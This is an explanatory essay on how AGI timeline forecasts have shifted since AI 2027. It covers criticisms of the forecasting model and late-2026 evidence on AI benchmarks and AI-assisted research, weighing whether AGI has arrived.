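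When Kokotajlo and Lifland published AI 2027, their own forecasts already put AGI later than the story did. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
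|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors had considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for AGI, but their median was later. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that they had pushed back a confident prediction of 2027. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 10%, yet think AGI will probably come after 2030. The newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Both men did later push their medians back by about three or four years in nine months, but they had moved them earlier by much more since 2021 or before.

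The forecasting model behind the story had a more serious problem. One version gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of METR's horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about 4, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it started at one second or one hour.

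The authors defended the curve's general shape. They argued that an AI that outdoes people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by this measure, so if AGI arrives, the curve has to bend upwards at some point. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open when the bend begins and how sharp it is. Lifland accepted some of the corrections and moved his median from 2031 to 2033 that July. A METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down also influenced him. The group replaced the model in December 2025.

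In the newest criticism, the November 2026 article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would suggest. The length of real tasks that AI can complete with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicts, so the gap is widening.

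Naam's evidence is closer to what an employer would care about than any benchmark. But it covers only four months, enough for about one doubling at the fast rate, and it depends on which jobs employees choose to hand over. If they give a better model messier work, its measured success could stay flat even as the model improves. Naam himself says the forecasters did their best without this kind of data and were often "stunningly accurate".

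### What AI can do in late 2026

AI now scores close to the maximum on some tests that were meant to last for years. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

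ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI scored under 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software it uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fair comparison with the March result, and it still shows a large rise in six months.

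AI companies also say that their models are starting to do AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the models.

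A more independent estimate came in November from a heavily redacted METR study, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The claim raised fears of a runaway process in which AI builds better AI.

A twofold speed-up would lead to a runaway process only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce the next one sooner, even as the easy ideas ran out. Progress should then get faster and faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a jump in pace in 2024 and then roughly steady growth of about 14 points a year up to September 2026. That growth would already include the effects of any help that AI gave its developers.

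METR has also tested whether AI can do research more cheaply than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the experiment, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, managed about 1% and 1.5%, which would have cost about $2,500 and $3,750 in human labour. Others made no real progress.

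The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, which left few easy gains. Astra is newer than any of these models and might do much better. Still, if AI research were about to accelerate rapidly without people, one would expect the best models of mid-2026 to beat volunteers on cost at a task with such a clear goal.

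AI also does worse when it can't check its success with an automatic test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published in November, and warns that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the longer tasks METR added still show exponential progress on some abilities. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

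In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), a group of Princeton researchers and others, had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may have preferred their own approach.

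### Has AGI already arrived?

Astra's release started a public argument about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web replied in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the near-perfect score depended on the software around the model. The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, disputed that it was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

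Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Nobody has shown that Astra meets the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, though it might meet a looser one. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues found that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, since people with the same training and data still reach very different conclusions.

METR's results from November count against strong AI having arrived. Designing AI evaluations is ordinary work for METR's staff and doesn't require a robot body. The models also had the advantage of knowing the field's published research, yet they produced nothing METR could use.
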